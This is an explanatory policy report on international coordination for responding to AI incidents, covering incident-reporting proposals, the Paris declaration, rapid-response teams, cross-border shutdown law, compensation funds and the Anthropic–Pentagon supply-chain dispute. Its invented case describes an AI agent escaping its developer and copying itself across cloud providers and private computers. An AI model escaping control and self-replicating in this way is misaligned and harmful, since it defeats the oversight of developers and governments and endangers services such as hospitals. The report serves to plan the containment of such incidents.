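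Many people support this idea, but mostly in general terms. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for rapid systems to report and classify incidents, and for secure channels between governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The World Internet Conference report argues that each organisation's responsibilities should match its actual control over models, permissions and applications. Under that principle, a cloud provider would be responsible for suspending an account, and a developer for explaining how its agent behaves.

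Six governments and ten companies signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face and OpenAI. The declaration, published by the Canadian prime minister's office, states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. According to *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) in Open Magazine, President Macron of France said that participants in the talks had backed faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents.

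According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the signatories also promised shutdown mechanisms, but CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the text is too weak. Support was also limited. Microsoft was the only one of the three largest cloud providers to sign on the day, and no Chinese company did. The US and Chinese governments did not sign either, so the countries with most of the leading developers have not accepted even the general principle in this form.

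Chatham House has a more concrete proposal for rapid-response teams of technical experts from allied countries, who would help diagnose a threat, advise governments and take part in the response. It suggests basing the teams in the international network of government AI safety institutes, whose members already test models together and have agreements with developers. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, mainly does testing. Its staff would need new mandates, night shifts and money before they could respond to emergencies.

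#### Singapore's reporting pilot

Wong proposed a smaller first step on 28 October, at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. Interested countries would agree on common incident categories and what information to record, then test secure ways to collect and exchange it. He compared this to the reporting of near misses in aviation. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that he also wanted small groups of countries from different regions to lead the practical work, building on existing efforts.

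The pilot would take reports from governments, businesses and others that use AI, because most current knowledge about the safety of advanced models comes from their developers. Participation would be voluntary, and the exchange would respect security and commercial secrets. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), Finland and Norway answered that experts from interested countries would hold further talks on AI safety, but they gave no timetable and did not say they had accepted the pilot. As of early December, there is no public sign that the pilot has started.

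The pilot is designed for learning, so it would not put anyone on call. It could still save time in an emergency, because two countries that already used the same categories and a tested secure connection would not have to argue about what "loss of control" means while an AI agent was spreading.

A joint network would also need governments that can authorise emergency action quickly, and many cannot yet. The World Internet Conference report assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. If nobody is on duty to give approval, an operator may wait for an order while the ministry assumes the operator is already acting.

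| Arrangement | Advocates | Legal authority | Speed | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States instruct their firms | Chinese emergency planners; signatories of the September call, who want a body to convene states; Chatham House on back-channels | Emergency law at home; consent or a treaty abroad | Can be fast within a country; slow between countries | A political quarrel or an absent official holds up a technical message |
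| Firms act and inform states | Frontier Model Forum, for most incidents; Chatham House on industry channels | Ownership and contracts | Fastest, if the firms know whom to call | The responsible firm says too little, or another firm refuses to help |
| Operators act under authority from states | Signatories of the Paris declaration, in general terms; World Internet Conference; Chatham House on response teams | Contracts, plus powers that states grant beforehand | Close to the firms' speed if the authority already exists | Operators and officials wait for each other |

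### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent escapes from an American developer and copies itself onto machines rented from two cloud providers, one with data centres in the United States and Germany and the other with data centres in Brazil. There are 100 copies when the developer notices, and the number doubles every six hours, so *t* hours later there are 100 × 2^(*t*/6) copies.

To stop the Brazilian copies through governments, the developer tells the US cybersecurity agency, which tells the State Department. The State Department contacts Brazil's foreign ministry, the ministry finds the agency that can order a shutdown, and that agency instructs the provider. The message changes hands five times. If the developer calls the provider directly, the message changes hands only twice, from the developer to the provider's security desk and then to the engineers who run the machines.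 We assume each hand-off takes four hours, including time to check that the message is genuine.

| Route | Delay | Growth | Copies at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five hand-offs through governments, four hours each | 20 hours | About 10 times | About 1,000 |
| Two hand-offs between operators, four hours each | 8 hours | About 2.5 times | About 250 |
| Five hand-offs through governments, 30 minutes each | 2.5 hours | About 1.3 times | About 130 |
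| One email that nobody reads for 36 hours | 36 hours | 64 times | 6,400 |

Direct contact saves 12 hours. The number of copies would double twice in that time, so direct contact leaves a quarter as many. But this advantage depends on people answering. A government route with staff on duty at every step would be faster than two companies that each take four hours to respond, and one unread email would cause a longer delay than either. Services Australia took roughly 36 hours to see OpenAI's message about the Medicare portal.

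Both providers also have to act quickly. Suppose each starts with 50 copies, and the American provider acts after eight hours while the Brazilian one waits 20 hours for an official order. By then about 500 copies are running in Brazil, half the total there would have been if both had waited. In the meantime, those copies could have opened new accounts with the American provider.

#### Slow detection

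Suppose that the agent began as a single copy and nobody noticed for three days. It would have doubled 12 times, to 4,096 copies. The operators' route would end with about 10,000 copies and the government route with about 41,000. Noticing the escape 12 hours earlier would reduce the final number of copies as much as switching from the government route to the operators' route.

OpenAI took eight days to receive an alert that led it to the Hugging Face breach. In that time, this agent would run out of machines, money or stolen accounts, since doubling 32 times would require resources for more than four billion copies. With detection that slow, a faster route would do little to limit the number of copies, but it would still shorten the time they had to do harm.

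#### Wrongly shutting down a hospital service

The providers look for accounts that behave like the agent's, and one match is an account that a hospital uses to deliver laboratory results. Its provider thinks there is a 70% chance that the account contains a copy of the agent. Let *H* be the harm a copy would do if left running for four hours, and *W* the harm to patients from four hours without results. Cutting the account off at once is better only if 0.7*H* is greater than 0.3*W*, so *W* must be less than about 2.3 times *H*.

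One copy out of 250 is unlikely to do much harm in four hours unless it is attacking something important, whereas a patient could die if test results are missing. The provider should therefore ring the hospital before acting. One copy would become about 1.6 on average during a four-hour delay, which is a small enough increase to accept. The provider should act immediately against an anonymous customer with 50 suspicious machines. Operators could act on most accounts immediately under a general rule and keep a short list of hospitals, emergency services and similar customers for which somebody must check first.

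#### Copies on private hardware

Finally, suppose that one copy in ten runs on a privately owned computer. After eight hours the two providers remove every copy from their clouds, which leaves about 25 of the 250. These keep doubling and reach 250 again about 20 hours later. States have those 20 hours to get warrants, ask network operators to block traffic and warn the owners of the computers.

If officials first hear about the agent when the providers have finished, the five hand-offs take up all of those 20 hours. Officials should therefore get the warning at the same time as the providers. The case assumes smooth growth and hand-offs of fixed length, and neither would be true in practice. But whatever the exact numbers, both routes need to start together whenever some copies are beyond the providers' reach.

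### Who may order a shutdown abroad?

A state generally may not use its enforcement powers on another state's territory without permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this rule in the *Lotus* case in 1927, and it still applies to police officers and soldiers. Cloud computing makes the rule harder to apply. The US government could order an American provider to switch off machines in Germany, and the provider's staff could do so from Seattle. No American official would enter Germany, but the German government might still see this as an exercise of US power on its territory.

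A police operation in January 2021 shows one way around the problem. Authorities in eight countries, including Germany, the Netherlands, Ukraine and the United States, together took over the servers that controlled the Emotet botnet. Police replaced the malicious software on the servers with their own file, which infected computers around the world then downloaded. The US Justice Department specified that foreign officers, not FBI agents, had replaced the file on servers outside the United States. Each force used its own legal powers, though the operation also changed computers in countries that had not taken part.

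States could respond to a spreading AI agent as they did to Emotet, with each state authorising the operators in its territory. The Emotet operation needed long preparation, however, so the authorisations would have to be in place before an AI emergency. For example, an agreement might let providers disconnect a machine in any member country for up to 24 hours if the developer and a government testing institute both confirmed that the machine held a copy of the agent. The provider would have to tell the local government immediately, and only that government could extend the shutdown.

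Chatham House recommends drafting such agreements now, even if states are not ready to sign them. It notes that American officials had a full draft of an international amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before countries adopted it in Kigali in 2016. Negotiators could settle the technical terms first and leave harder questions, such as enforcement and limits on sovereignty, for later. This approach is sensible, but it would postpone the question of sovereignty, which is the most important one when someone wants to turn off a machine in another country.

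A government that acted abroad without permission could plead necessity. Under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, this defence requires that the act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and that it did not seriously damage another state's essential interests. The second condition would be hard to meet if the act also disabled a foreign hospital.

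### Who pays for mistakes?

Cloud contracts usually limit what a provider owes a customer for lost service, often to a refund or credit. If a provider disconnected a hospital by mistake, the hospital would therefore bear most of the cost. A government that ordered the shutdown might owe compensation under its own law, but a foreign hospital could have trouble claiming it.

Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches a satellite or other object into space must pay for any damage it does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. A similar rule for AI would let Brazil claim compensation from the United States for harm caused by an American AI agent. The American government is unlikely to accept such a rule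 while it regulates its developers so lightly.

Oil spill compensation may offer a better model. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay into an international fund, which compensates victims when the ship's owner and insurer cannot cover the damage. Large developers and cloud providers could pay into a similar fund that quickly compensated anyone they wrongly disconnected, and settle who was to blame later. Providers would also find it easier to act at short notice if they knew the fund would compensate people harmed by their mistakes, although a fund that paid for everything might make them careless.

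### When the power to intervene alarms a state

A developer's ability to change or withdraw its models is useful in an emergency, but a government that depends on those models may see it as a threat. The US Department of Defense has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

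On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

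The dispute was over limits on the military's use of Claude, and nobody had tried to shut down a model in an emergency. The California ruling also suggests that the government had motives besides security. Still, a court has now accepted that a supplier's control over its own model can endanger the customer, and other governments can use the same reasoning.

A government that worries about this may insist on a copy that runs on its own machines and that the developer cannot alter. If that copy misbehaved, the developer could do little more about it than it could with an open-weight model. Foreign governments have even more reason to worry, since a decision by an American company or an order from Washington could cut off their service. Some may turn to open-weight models for this reason alone, which would leave fewer systems that anyone can stop remotely.

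A joint network could reduce these fears by limiting what operators may do. Its rules could allow a temporary shutdown but forbid any other change to a model, and require the operator to keep a record that the affected government can inspect. Military systems would probably need separate arrangements. The World Internet Conference report does not cover them, and armed forces are unlikely to let a foreign company's on-call engineer control their systems.

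### Countries without large AI firms

Most countries have no leading AI developer or large cloud provider, so they would have little influence over a network of operators. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that many developing countries depend on technology from the United States or China and care more about access to it than about regulating it. Their governments may hesitate to complain when a foreign firm's agent does damage, let alone order the firm to stop.

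The choice of forum affects who is heard. Kenya and South Africa signed the September call, which also asks that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted testing. None of the six governments that first signed the Paris declaration was from Africa or Latin America. Chatham House suggests building response teams on groups such as the EU, the G7, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, because their members already trust each other. Such a network could start sooner, but it would leave out most of Africa and Latin America, where an AI agent could still attack hospitals or hide on rented machines.

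Countries without AI firms could still have specific rights in a joint network. A government could have the right to be warned whenever an AI agent was running on machines in its territory or harming people there. It could also have a say before anyone shut down a service that its hospitals or power stations used. All member states could vote on what counts as an emergency, even if only a few had operators that could respond to one. National response teams could receive the warnings, though countries without a team would need help setting one up.

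These countries also have information that developers need. Singapore's pilot would collect reports from users, who are everywhere. A clinic in Nairobi or a bank in Lima might be the first to notice an agent doing something nobody had asked for, and under the pilot its government could pass that on even if the country had no AI company of its own.
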